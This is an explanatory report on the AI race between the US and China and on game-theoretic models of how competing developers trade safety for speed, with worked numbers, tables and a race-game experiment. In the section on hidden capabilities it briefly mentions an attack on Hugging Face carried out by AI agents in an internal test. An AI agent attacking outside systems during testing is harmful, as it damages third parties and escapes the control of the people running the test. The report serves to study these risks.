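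Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". The article suggests that Chinese developers increasingly take AGI seriously but think less about AI far beyond human abilities. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival, but it did not call for slowing down.

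The answer also depends on which of the five contests in Jackson's list is being considered. The judgements below apply the definition of a race to each.

| Contest | Does one country's speed give the other more reason to hurry? |
|---|---|
| Developing AGI | Yes, if the first to reach it gains a lasting advantage, which nobody knows |
| Adopting AI across the economy | Mostly not, since a late adopter still becomes more productive |
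| Dominating the global market | Partly, because some customers will be reluctant to switch suppliers later |
| Using AI in armies and intelligence services | Yes, as in other arms races |
| Avoiding a race to the bottom in safety | No, since both countries gain if both take care |

Jackson also questions how much reaching AGI first would matter. The winner would only be starting to receive the benefits, and accidents would reduce them. Suppose country A starts using advanced AI two years before country B. Both get benefits of 100 a year, but accidents reduce A's by 40 and B's by only 20. A gains 60 a year and B 80, so B's total equals A's eight years after A started. This calculation would be irrelevant if A could use its two-year lead to stop B from ever catching up.

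### Is the race a harmful story?

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, a 2018 paper by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, warns that talk of a race could do harm even if nobody is racing. Such talk encourages people to see other countries' progress as a threat, which makes cooperation harder, and it could start a real race in which developers neglect safety. The paper suggests describing AI as a shared project that benefits everyone.

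Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, objected in 2021 to the phrase "AI arms race". Scholars generally reserve the term for unusually rapid military growth driven by competition, whereas AI accounted for less than 1 per cent of American defence spending. He still worried that militaries would cut short their testing for fear of falling behind. His spending figure is old and left out private companies, whose models have military uses regardless of who funds them.

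More recently, Qian has argued that Americans who say the US can't slow down because of China often mistake China's ambitions for achievements and its resources for capabilities. For instance, they assume that a large population under surveillance gives China better data for AI. But developers in both countries train their models on much the same internet data, only about 1.1 per cent of which is in Chinese, and recent progress has depended more on specialised training data, which China's industry has only begun to produce.

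This is good evidence that China isn't about to overtake the United States, but weaker evidence that the two aren't racing, because a rival six months behind is close enough to give the leader a reason to hurry. In the patent models, a follower that might leapfrog also gives the leader a reason to hurry.

Trump is sure that AI is a race. "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" he wrote in September 2026, in a post quoted in TechRadar's *'Whoever wins AI, wins!' Trump warns 'traitors and leakers' to 'beware'*. Asked whether he worried that AI might cause human extinction, he said no, and that he was worried about losing the race. He didn't explain what the winner would get. OpenAI has also called AI a race that the United States "can and must win" while arguing for more infrastructure, and it would benefit from that infrastructure.

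A better argument for taking the race seriously is that the two governments' actions already affect each other. In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese state magazine *Beijing Review*, Edemilson Paraná describes how American export controls strengthen China's drive for self-reliance, and Chinese advances then strengthen the case in Washington for tighter controls. This resembles Richardson's pattern of reaction, although the magazine has an interest in blaming American policy.

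Paraná concludes that calling a competition a race can help make it one, because each government comes to believe that its own restraint will let the other get ahead. But the two governments have begun to talk. After meeting President Xi in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed to "some joint guardrails" for AI, though China's account of the meeting gave few details.

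## Why competitors trade safety for speed

A developer that wants to finish sooner can hire more people, buy more chips or skip tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company may lose customers to a less careful competitor if it delays a release for extra testing. Game theorists have tried to work out how much safety competitors give up under this pressure, and much of their work builds on a model from 2013.

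### The basic model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI:

- Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *m*.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution).
- A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI.
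- The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely.

Enmity, *e*, is how bad it is for one team if another succeeds. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

The upper limit on capability, *m*, determines how much capability matters compared with haste. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, which is a large gain if capabilities range from 0 to 1.5 but a small one if they range from 0 to 10.

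Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when developers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Every team is then in the same position, so they all choose the same *s* in equilibrium. To find it, suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount *d*:

- Its chance of winning rises by *d*/*m*. Winning gives it *s* on average and losing gives it (1 − *e*)*s*, so winning is worth *es* more. The expected gain is *d* × *es*/*m*.
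- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster by *d*. The expected loss is *d*/*n*.

No team gains by changing its safety when these are equal, so *es*/*m* = 1/*n*, which gives

*s* = *m*/(*en*)

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − *s*.

With two teams, an enmity of 1 and *m* = 1.5, each team chooses a safety level of *s* = 0.75, and the probability of disaster is 25 per cent. If one team cut its safety by a further 0.01, its chance of winning would rise by about 0.0067. Winning is worth 0.75, so the team would gain 0.005. An equal loss would cancel this gain, because half the time the team would have won anyway, and its AI would now be 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster.

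Both teams would prefer that they both choose full safety. Each would still win half the time, and its average payoff would be 0.5 instead of 0.375. But as in the prisoner's dilemma, this outcome is unstable because either team could gain by cutting safety a little.

### More teams, less enmity

The table gives the probability of disaster for this example and three variations on it, using the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

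| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *m* = 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams instead of two | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Enmity of 0.5 instead of 1 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Capabilities up to 3 instead of 1.5 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

With five teams, each wins only a fifth of the time, so making its own AI riskier does it less harm on average than it would with fewer teams. A given cut in safety still raises its chance of winning by just as much, so teams keep cutting safety until *s* is 0.3.

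Adding teams can reduce the danger. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the biggest risks, but they are less likely to beat four rivals than one. If capabilities range up to 6 and enmity is 0.5, increasing the number of teams from two to five lowers the risk from about 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

Halving enmity makes losing to a careful rival half as good as winning, so teams gain less from cutting safety. If the teams have no information about their capabilities, neither cuts safety at all. When they know their capabilities, lower enmity reduces the risk, but about a third of races still end in disaster. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

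Another way is to share the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) examines a proposal that companies promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. Suppose the two teams in the main example each pledge half the prize to good causes, and value money given to those causes half as much as money they keep. A team then gets 0.75 if it wins safely and 0.25 if its rival does, instead of 1 and 0. The gap between winning and losing is now too small to justify cutting any safety, so the risk without information falls from 25 per cent to zero, and each team's average payoff rises from 0.375 to 0.5. However, the teams have to believe each other's pledges, and the winner might be powerful enough to break its own.

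### Is it dangerous to know a rival's strength?

In the table's top row, the risk doubles when each team learns its own capability. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by cutting safety, because it would rarely win otherwise. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found a similar tendency among people who were behind in a race game.

With two teams and an enmity of 1, a team with capability *c* and safety level *s* gets an average payoff of *s* if it wins, and its chance of winning is proportional to *c* − *s*. Its expected payoff is therefore proportional to *s*(*c* − *s*), which is greatest when *s* = *c*/2. A team with the highest possible capability, 1.5, chooses a safety level of 0.75, and less capable teams choose lower levels. The more capable team always wins and has an average capability of 1, so the winner's average safety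 level is 0.5.

When everyone knows everything, the stronger team only has to stay ahead of a rival that is willing to take no precautions. It can therefore choose a safety level equal to its lead, up to a maximum of 1. The average lead is 0.5, but average safety is about 0.48 because any lead beyond 1 adds no safety.

These averages hide a great deal of variation. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, show that learning a rival's capability has two opposed effects. Rivals that turn out to be far apart compete less, while rivals that turn out to be close cut safety drastically. Two cases from the main example show both effects:

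| Capabilities of the two teams | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 and 0.2 | 30% | 0% |
| 1.0 and 0.9 | 50% | 90% |

Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein as later saying that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known Germany would fail to build one. But better information does not always slow a race. The United States kept building missiles after it learned that it was ahead.

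The balance between the two effects depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance adds to the chance of winning. In the 2013 model, even the smallest lead guarantees a win. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow a competitor who is behind to win by luck. In their formula, a lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning at a decisiveness of 1, 65 per cent at 6 and 88 per cent at 20.

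They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners gives a bigger advantage, and that making capabilities public is riskier than keeping them private only in highly decisive races. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an earlier draft of the same work, puts that threshold at a decisiveness of about 6 in one set of simulations. In less decisive races, where luck matters more, a team that knows it is far ahead or far behind has little reason to cut safety, whereas a team that doesn't know its position keeps taking risks in case the race is close.

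The claim that information is dangerous is therefore weaker than it first appears. Ignorance is safest in both models, but only if teams don't know even their own capability, and companies that publish test scores with each new model know something about theirs. Their realistic choice is between keeping that knowledge private and making it public. In the table, making it public barely changes the risk in the main example, lowers it slightly when enmity is halved, and doubles it when capabilities go up to 3. Secrecy can also make agreements harder to reach, as Armstrong and colleagues concede, but the model omits this effect.

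### More companies in the race

A company has to divide its chips and researchers between making its AI more powerful and making it safer. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model this choice for companies racing to build AGI in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, if the same total resources are spread over more companies, more of the total goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

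Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds an effect in the same direction using a model with more detail about timing. The model covers the period from when AI can automate the engineering of new AI to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The hazard, or monthly rate of disaster, rises with capability and falls as safety research accumulates.

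| | Length of the period (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 28 | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 15 | 81% |
| Three labs, half as decisive | 29 | 49% |
| Three labs, prize unrelated to speed | 55 | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 69 | 6% |

These percentages are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the other settings to fit them. The differences between the rows are more informative than the percentages themselves, although those differences also depend on the settings.

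The three labs in Gan's model hurry for two reasons. First, arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning the prize. Second, a catastrophe would ruin all three labs, but each counts only its own loss and ignores the others' (an externality). If the prize stops depending on speed, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 per cent. If the labs still compete for the prize but each counts all the danger it creates, the risk falls to 33 per cent. The two causes strengthen each other, so the danger can't be divided exactly between them.

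Competition can also undo part of a safety improvement. In Gan's model, when every lab must devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 per cent, the labs respond by raising the share they devote to capability from 50 to 75 per cent. The risk still falls, but only to 54 per cent. For this reason, Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before under the White House accord of September 2026, in which six companies agreed to safety audits but not to any limit on speed.

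In the 2013 model, publishing only capabilities, such as test scores, shows a lab that is behind how far it has to go. In Gan's model, if every lab immediately publishes its discoveries about how to make AI more capable, no lab can get ahead, and all of them slow to the pace of the common rule. Real companies would be tempted to withhold their best ideas or publish them late. Foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out, could also use the discoveries, and so could the attackers who gain from openness in other fields.

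### Racing for a prize that isn't worth winning

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size above which companies race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three work, reports Dziuda's explanation that a company that stays out suffers from a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

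Some invented numbers show how this can be rational. Suppose that the first AGI has a 50 per cent chance of causing a disaster, whoever builds it. A disaster costs every company 100, and a safe AGI is worth 80 to the company that built it. If two companies race, each has an even chance of winning. One company's expected payoffs are:

| | Rival stays out | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Company stays out | 0 | −50 |
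| Company builds | −10 | −30 |

The company would rather nobody built AGI, and it wouldn't build if its rival stayed out. If its rival is building, though, it loses less by building too. This is an assurance game, and the company will stay out only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will too. A chief executive in this position could sincerely warn that AI might be catastrophic, ask the government for rules that bind everyone, and keep building in the meantime.

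If a company's rival is already building, the size of the disaster doesn't change whether the company is better off joining. If the loss from a disaster were 1,000 instead of 100, the right-hand column would show −500 and −480, and joining would still be better by 20. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the same conclusion with a different model, in which the risk appears in every player's payoff and so cancels out of the decision about when to deploy.

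This cancelling happens only if the company's own entry doesn't change the chance of disaster. Suppose instead that a second competitor makes both hurry, raising the chance from 50 to 55 per cent. If the loss from a disaster is 100, joining gives −37, which is still better than staying out. If the loss is 1,000, joining gives −532 and staying out gives −500. A worse disaster can therefore deter a company that knows it would add to the risk. Since more competitors usually add to the risk in the other models, complete cancelling looks like a special case.

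Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the number of companies is above or below the critical size. With few companies, extra resources can make the outcome safer because companies spend some of the resources on safety. Limiting everyone's chips could therefore increase the risk in a small industry, while merging companies and then supporting the ones that remain might reduce it. The models differ on how competitors respond if one company slows down on its own. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect them to slow down too if the company's commitment is credible. In Gan's model, they may speed up slightly instead, depending on how large the prize is compared with what a losing lab keeps.

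### When safety costs little, or sells

All these results depend on safety slowing a developer down. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) varies how much performance a developer loses by being safe. Even closely matched developers stay careful if the loss is small, but if it is large, subsidies that help the weaker developer catch up encourage both to neglect safety. Research that reduces this loss could therefore reduce the danger without anyone having to agree to slow down.

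Safety is sometimes a selling point. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives the example of travel agencies that use AI chatbots to answer customers. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice about cancellations damages the agency's reputation. An agency with a more reliable chatbot has lower costs and takes business from its rivals, so competition generally makes agencies spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profits.

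The company that supplies the underlying model may spend too little on safety, because its safety work improves every agency's chatbot but the fees it negotiates give it only part of the benefit. Tsoy finds that a legal minimum raises spending on safety, although a very strict one could drive the supplier out of the market.

Demand for safety also varies by customer (CNAS, 2026). A regulated bank will probably care more about it than someone who wants help writing a poem.

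Tsoy's conclusions cover ordinary errors and explicitly exclude catastrophes. Customers can notice bad advice and switch products, but they can't learn from experience which developer is least likely to cause a catastrophe that has never happened. Most of the people such a catastrophe would harm may not be customers. The assumption that safety slows developers down is therefore more realistic for catastrophic risks than for everyday reliability.

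*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that AI companies are largely putting off work on catastrophic risks, partly because a start-up that stops growing can lose its investors. It proposes compulsory insurance, which would make companies pay now for the risk of a future catastrophe. Insurers would also require minimum precautions, since they have no products of their own to rush to market.

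### More than one winner, and more than one choice

In the 2013 model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. If several companies have powerful systems by the end of the race, a careless loser can cause one too. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race becomes more dangerous the more the overall risk depends on the loser's safety. Losers tend to be the weaker competitors, which take fewer precautions, and each side can also leave some of the work of preventing a disaster to the other.

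Suppose the two teams in the no-information version of the main example contribute equally to overall safety. A safety cut by one team then raises the chance of disaster by only half as much as before, but it increases that team's chance of winning by the same amount as before. So each team halves its safety to 0.375, and the risk of disaster rises from 25 to about 62 per cent.

In these models, a race can also be less risky when it has several winners. If a company can still profit from coming second, it has less enmity towards its rivals and the race is less decisive, both of which reduce the risk. Coming second can even be an advantage. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that companies may release AI too early to get ahead, but may also wait too long to learn from a rival's mistakes. Premature release is more likely when the companies' technologies are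 similar.

The 2013 model's most robust result is that enmity between competitors increases risk, since Emery-Xu and colleagues still find this when luck matters and the loser can cause harm. The result that more competitors increase risk is fairly robust for catastrophic risks, but the effect can reverse when only weak teams take chances or when customers reward safety. The result that information increases risk is the least robust.

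In the 2013 model and those by Emery-Xu and colleagues and by Gan, each competitor chooses a level of safety or speed only once, so it can't offer to slow down for as long as its rival does, or speed up again if the rival breaks its word. Real developers can watch each other for years, and models such as those in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) let competitors respond to each other over time.

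## When competitors hold back without being forced

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he said he thought so. Dario Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In a second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh work out when profit-seeking companies would slow down without such an agreement.

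### Racing and pacing compared

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two companies. Each chooses its speed of development at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and can see how capable the other's AI is. Safety research and institutions determine the safety threshold, which is the level of capability the world can handle without danger, and they improve at a fixed speed, *g*, that is less than full speed.

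If the more capable company goes above the threshold, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Until a disaster happens, a company's profits grow at a rate *α* if it develops at full speed and shrink at a smaller rate *β* if its rival does. The companies are "racing" when both develop at full speed and "pacing" when both stay on the threshold by developing at speed *g*.

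If a company's profit starts at 1 a year and grows at a rate *n*, but a disaster with a constant hazard *λ* could end it, the stream of profits is worth 1/(*r* + *λ* − *n*) today. The discount rate *r* measures how much less the company values later profits.

- If both companies pace, their profits grow at *g*(*α* − *β*) and there is no hazard, so each company is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)).
- If both race, their profits grow at *α* − *β* but face the hazard, so each is worth 1/(*r* + *λ* − (*α* − *β*)).

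Pacing is worth more when *λ* > (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). The left side is the danger the companies avoid, and the right side is the growth they give up.

Suppose safety advances at half of full speed, so *g* = 0.5. Suppose also that a company's own full-speed development adds 20 per cent a year to its profits and its rival's takes away 10 per cent, so *α* − *β* = 0.10. Pacing is then better for both companies if the hazard is above 5 per cent a year.

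Below 5 per cent, pacing can't last, because a company does better in a joint race than by pacing. If it breaks away, it does at least as well as it would in a joint race, whatever its rival does.

### Three regions

Above 5 per cent, pacing is an equilibrium if each company can see what the other is doing. For example, both can pace until one starts racing, and then both race forever. But racing may also be an equilibrium, so the companies may race even though pacing is better for both.

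Suppose one company is slightly ahead and expects its rival to race whatever happens. If the leader slows to speed *g*, it gives up half of its own 20 per cent growth, or 10 per cent a year. Slowing down alone is therefore worthwhile only if the hazard is above (1 − *g*)*α*, which is 10 per cent here. If both companies slow down, each gives up only 5 per cent, because each also suffers less from the other's progress.

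The table below uses these numbers and a discount rate of 15 per cent. The last column is about hidden capabilities, which come next.

| Hazard per year | Value of racing | Value of pacing | Equilibria if capabilities are visible | Longest delay in seeing a rival's progress that pacing can survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12.5 | 10 | Only racing | None |
| 6% | 9.1 | 10 | Both | 2.1 years |
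| 8% | 7.7 | 10 | Both | 8.2 years |
| 12% | 5.9 | 10 | Only pacing | Any |

Between 5 and 10 per cent, the companies are in an assurance game, and neither can bring about pacing just by slowing down.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If safety advanced at 80 per cent of full speed instead of 50, the two cut-offs would fall from 5 and 10 per cent to 2 and 4 per cent. A more dangerous technology also makes pacing easier, since the companies have more to lose. But in this model the companies count only their own profits, so the risk of a disaster that killed many people but left the companies in business would not restrain them.

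Whether companies hold back also depends on how far their capability already exceeds the safety threshold. Suppose the hazard is 8 per cent and both companies are more than about 1.1 years of full-speed progress above the threshold. They would have to pause for more than 2.3 years before safety caught up, and the danger would continue throughout the pause. Both would do better to race, even though they would have paced if they had started on the threshold.

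### Hidden capabilities

AI companies use new systems internally before they release them. A version of the model reflects this by assuming that a rival learns of a company's progress only after a fixed delay. A company that stops holding back can race unseen during that time and build a lead that its rival can never close, even if the rival starts racing as soon as it finds out.

At a hazard of 6 per cent, pacing survives delays of up to 2.1 years, which seems comfortable for an industry that releases models every few months. The longest workable delay shrinks quickly near the lower cut-off, to only about five months at a hazard of 5.2 per cent.

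*Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that companies could shorten the delay by letting an outside evaluator, such as METR, follow their internal research. The evaluator would have to report each company's progress to its rivals, or at least warn them if the company sped up, because a confidential safety check would not shorten the delay.

The model also assumes that an AI system creates no danger until its release. That assumption is too optimistic, because the attack on Hugging Face came from agents in an internal test. If hidden systems can cause disasters, a company that races in secret faces the danger sooner, which gives it less reason to cheat. But it also exposes everyone else to a danger they can't see.

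### When stopping is permanent

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a company develops at full speed until it stops, and that it can never start again. Only new development creates danger, so the danger ends when both companies have stopped. They keep the profits from what they have already built.

Suppose the hazard starts at 5 per cent a year and doubles every two years, while *α* and *β* are still 20 and 10 per cent. A company whose rival has stopped gains 20 per cent a year by continuing, so it stops once the hazard reaches 20 per cent, after four years. A company that stops at that point can count on its rival to stop too, as soon as the rival notices. So neither company continues for longer than four years.

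Two companies that advance together gain only 10 per cent a year, so both would do better to stop after two years, when the hazard reaches 10 per cent. But if one stopped then, the other would carry on alone until the fourth year. The chance of a disaster is about 13 per cent if both stop after two years and 35 per cent if they stop after four. So even when each company sees immediately that its rival has stopped, they go further than either would like.

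Delays in discovering that a rival has stopped can make this much worse. Suppose the hazard is a constant 25 per cent a year, at which two companies that could immediately see each other stop would both stop at once. If the discovery takes more than five years on average, a company that stops expects to fall too far behind before its rival follows. It then becomes an equilibrium for both to race until disaster strikes.

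### Trust in a rival's good sense

Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that suspect their rival might never stop, even when stopping is in its interest. Take the same 25 per cent hazard, and suppose each company thinks there is a 65 per cent chance that its rival is rational. Their formulas give these results:

| Average time to learn that a rival has stopped | What rational companies do |
|---|---|
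| 5 years | Either both stop at once or both race forever |
| 3 years | Race forever in every equilibrium |
| 1 year | Race forever with a probability of at most 16% |

Cutting the delay from five years to three makes things worse, because a company then does better to carry on until it learns that its rival has stopped than to stop at the same time. Both companies reason this way, so neither stops. Cutting the delay to one year helps because a company is then willing to stop first, knowing that a rational rival will soon follow.

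More trust would also help. If news takes three years to arrive, the companies can stop together once each is at least 68 per cent sure that the other is rational.

Some of these results assume that stopping is permanent and ends the danger. If a company could start again later, the four-year limit in the earlier example would no longer hold, and the threat of restarting could support either an earlier stop or a longer race. If the danger continued after both companies stopped, a high but steady hazard would not make them stop, because they would face the same danger either way. They would have a reason to stop only if the hazard were rising fast enough.

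### Waiting to learn

A competitor may also hold back because it expects to understand the technology better later. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) models two states competing to be first to use a risky technology, such as an AI weapon. Each state is at one of three levels of knowledge, and the technology is safe at the highest level. In each period, a state has some chance of moving up a level. It can wait, use the most powerful version it can build, or use a weaker version that it understands better.

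Suppose two states are level and each has an even chance of winning if both wait. As in the one-shot race model, a state's payoff falls by 1 in a disaster and by the enmity, *e*, if it loses the race, so waiting lowers its expected payoff by *e*/2. A state that uses the weaker version now has a 19 per cent chance of winning and a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Compared with waiting, its expected gain from winning is 0.19 × *e*/2, and its expected loss from disaster is 0.01 × (1 − *e*/2). These are equal when *e* is 0.1, so the states wait only if losing is at most a tenth as bad as a disaster. Between bitter rivals, even a small chance of winning early can outweigh the benefit of learning more.

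A state that has fallen behind may be more dangerous than one level with its rival. If enmity is high and its less advanced technology has a fair chance of working, the state may gamble on using that technology before understanding it. Once it catches up, it can get the same performance more safely. But a state so far behind that a gamble would almost certainly fail has no reason to take one, so helping it catch up partway could increase the danger.

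Safety research can backfire in this model too. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both states use their most powerful version at every stage if it has less than about a 17 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Above about 20 per cent, both wait at first, and they use a safer version if they draw level. Reducing the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore make a disaster more likely, because the states would stop being careful, although reducing it much further would make everyone safer.

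### What a month of delay is worth

In Gan's model, three labs each choose their speed once and can't respond to each other. A month of delay gives safety research more time but also adds a month of exposure to existing systems. Each lab slows down only as long as an extra month removes enough danger to justify the delay.

Gan calls the required reduction in danger a hurdle. For labs that race, it is about 8.3 per cent a month, which means that a month's delay must lower the total hazard, added up over the whole period, by about 0.083. It has three parts:

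- **Discounting (0.25).** Profits that arrive a month later are worth slightly less.
- **The hazard externality (0.50).** Each lab counts only a third of the danger that its speed creates for all three.
- **The contest (7.5).** A lab that arrives a month later is less likely to win the prize.

A month's delay lowers a lab's expected payoff by 0.25 per cent through discounting and 2.5 per cent through a lower chance of winning, or 2.75 per cent in all. Because the lab counts only a third of the danger, the delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the total danger by three times as much, or 8.25 per cent. Under a common rule that slows all three labs equally, no lab's chance of winning falls and the labs together count all of the danger, so the required reduction is only 0.25 per cent.

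| | Speed helps a lab win the prize | Speed doesn't affect who wins |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab counts a third of the danger it adds | Hurdle 8.25%, catastrophe risk 75% | Hurdle 0.75%, risk 12% |
| Each lab counts all of the danger it adds | Hurdle 2.75%, risk 33% | Hurdle 0.25%, risk 6% |

Risk is 69 percentage points higher under the race than under the common rule. Removing the contest first lowers risk by 63 points, or 91 per cent of the difference. If the labs already count all the danger they add, removing the contest lowers it by only 27 points, or 39 per cent. The contest and the labs' failure to count all that danger strengthen each other's effects, so neither percentage is the contest's true share of the difference.

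### Assumptions behind the numbers

These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on making AI more capable, then set the importance of a head start so that the labs would choose that share. Since discounting and the externality together account for only 0.75 of the 8.25 per cent, the contest had to account for the rest. Its large role therefore comes partly from the assumptions.

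If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the racing hurdle falls to 1.7 per cent. The contest's share of the difference in risk is then 69 or 20 per cent, depending on the order. The method stops working below a risk of about 12 per cent, because the labs would want to go faster than the assumed speed even without a contest. In surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites, the median estimate of the risk is 5 to 10 per cent, although the questions weren't specifically about a full-speed race.

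The common rule is also extreme. It lets labs spend only 0.06 per cent of their computing power on making AI more capable. They still finish in 69 months, compared with 18 for racing labs, because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever they do. By the end they would have nearly 3,000 times as much as they started with. Companies would probably buy fewer chips if a rule stopped them from using the chips for their main purpose. A more plausible comparison is with a rule that could delay AI by at most a year, which would reduce the risk by less, to 47 per cent.

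### One careful company, open research and the White House accord

If only one of Gan's three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut the share of computing power they spend on capability from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent, only 27 per cent of the reduction the common rule would achieve.

Publishing every discovery immediately slows the labs to the pace of the common rule because it removes both the contest and the externality. Each lab still counts only a third of the danger, but its own spending also has only a third of the effect on when AI arrives, so the two fractions cancel out. If labs delay publication, a head start is an advantage again for as long as the delay lasts.

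Gan predicts that the White House accord won't slow the race because safety audits don't change the hurdle. The audits could still make development safer. If they made safety research 25 per cent more productive and the labs kept their speed, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. But the labs would respond by going faster, so the risk would fall only to 66 per cent.

Gan also argues that a voluntary promise to slow down would not hold, since each lab would gain by breaking it. This conclusion follows from the assumption that the labs choose only once. With Gan's numbers, each lab's expected payoff is about 3.3 times as high under the common rule as in the race. If the labs could watch each other and speed up when someone cheated, as in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, that difference might be enough to make them keep their promise. The prediction about the accord is stronger, because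 the accord includes no promise about speed.

### Where the models agree and conflict

In all four models, competitors may go faster than is best for them as a group, even though a disaster would hurt them too. The models' results differ on whether more openness helps, largely because "openness" doesn't mean the same thing in all of them.

| What competitors can see | Model | Effect |
|---|---|---|
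| Unreleased capabilities | *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Makes pacing easier to sustain |
| Whether a rival has stopped | Fudenberg and Koh | Helps if news is fast, but a partial improvement can do harm when trust is limited |
| All discoveries, at once | Gan | Removes the advantage of racing |
| A rival's technology | Stafford and colleagues | Can make a reckless laggard more careful, or give a weak one the means to gamble |

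These results are compatible, because a company could show an evaluator how capable its unreleased model is without explaining how to build it. That would help its rivals check that it was pacing without helping a weaker competitor catch up.

More competitors usually make restraint harder. The racing hurdle in Gan's model is 5 per cent for two labs, 8.3 per cent for three and 10.6 per cent for four. If each new lab adds its own danger instead of sharing a fixed total, each may slow down as the number of labs grows, but the overall risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. By contrast, Fudenberg and Koh point out that the limit on the race in *Racing to Ruin* extends to any number of companies, because each one that stops gives the rest a reason to stop. This requires every company to see immediately when another stops, which is harder with ten companies than with two.

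The most important unknown is how much danger a delay removes. If safety research made no progress over time, a delay in Gan's model would only prolong exposure to existing systems, and even a common rule would not slow the labs. If safety research progresses quickly, companies may find it worthwhile to wait even when they care only about their own profits. In the example with two companies, pacing is impossible at a hazard of 4 per cent a year but possible at 6 per cent. Nobody can yet measure the danger of advanced AI precisely enough to tell the two apart.

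## How people and AI companies behave under competitive pressure

The models of pacing assume that competitors work out what is best for them and then do it. Real people may instead copy a rival, act out of habit or misjudge the odds. Researchers have tested this by paying volunteers to play a simplified AI race. AI companies' decisions also offer evidence. Far more is at stake in these decisions than in the experiments, but they have many more possible causes.

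### The race game

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, designed the game that the later experiments build on. Two developers must complete a fixed number of steps, and in each round each developer chooses to be safe or unsafe.

- A safe developer moves at speed 1 and pays 1 for its precautions. An unsafe one moves faster, usually at speed 1.5, and pays nothing.
- The two developers split a payment of 4 each round in proportion to their speed.
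- The first to finish wins a much larger prize, or they share it if they tie.
- A developer that is always unsafe loses everything with probability *p*. One that is unsafe half the time runs half that risk.

Inspectors may also catch an unsafe developer, which then earns nothing for that round.

Suppose the prize is so large and so close that the payments from each round hardly matter. Two safe developers each get half the prize. Two unsafe developers also get half each, but they finish 1.5 times as fast, and each keeps its half with probability 1 − *p*. On average, each developer earns more per round when both are safe than when both are unsafe if 1.5(1 − *p*) is less than 1, or *p* is above 1/3.

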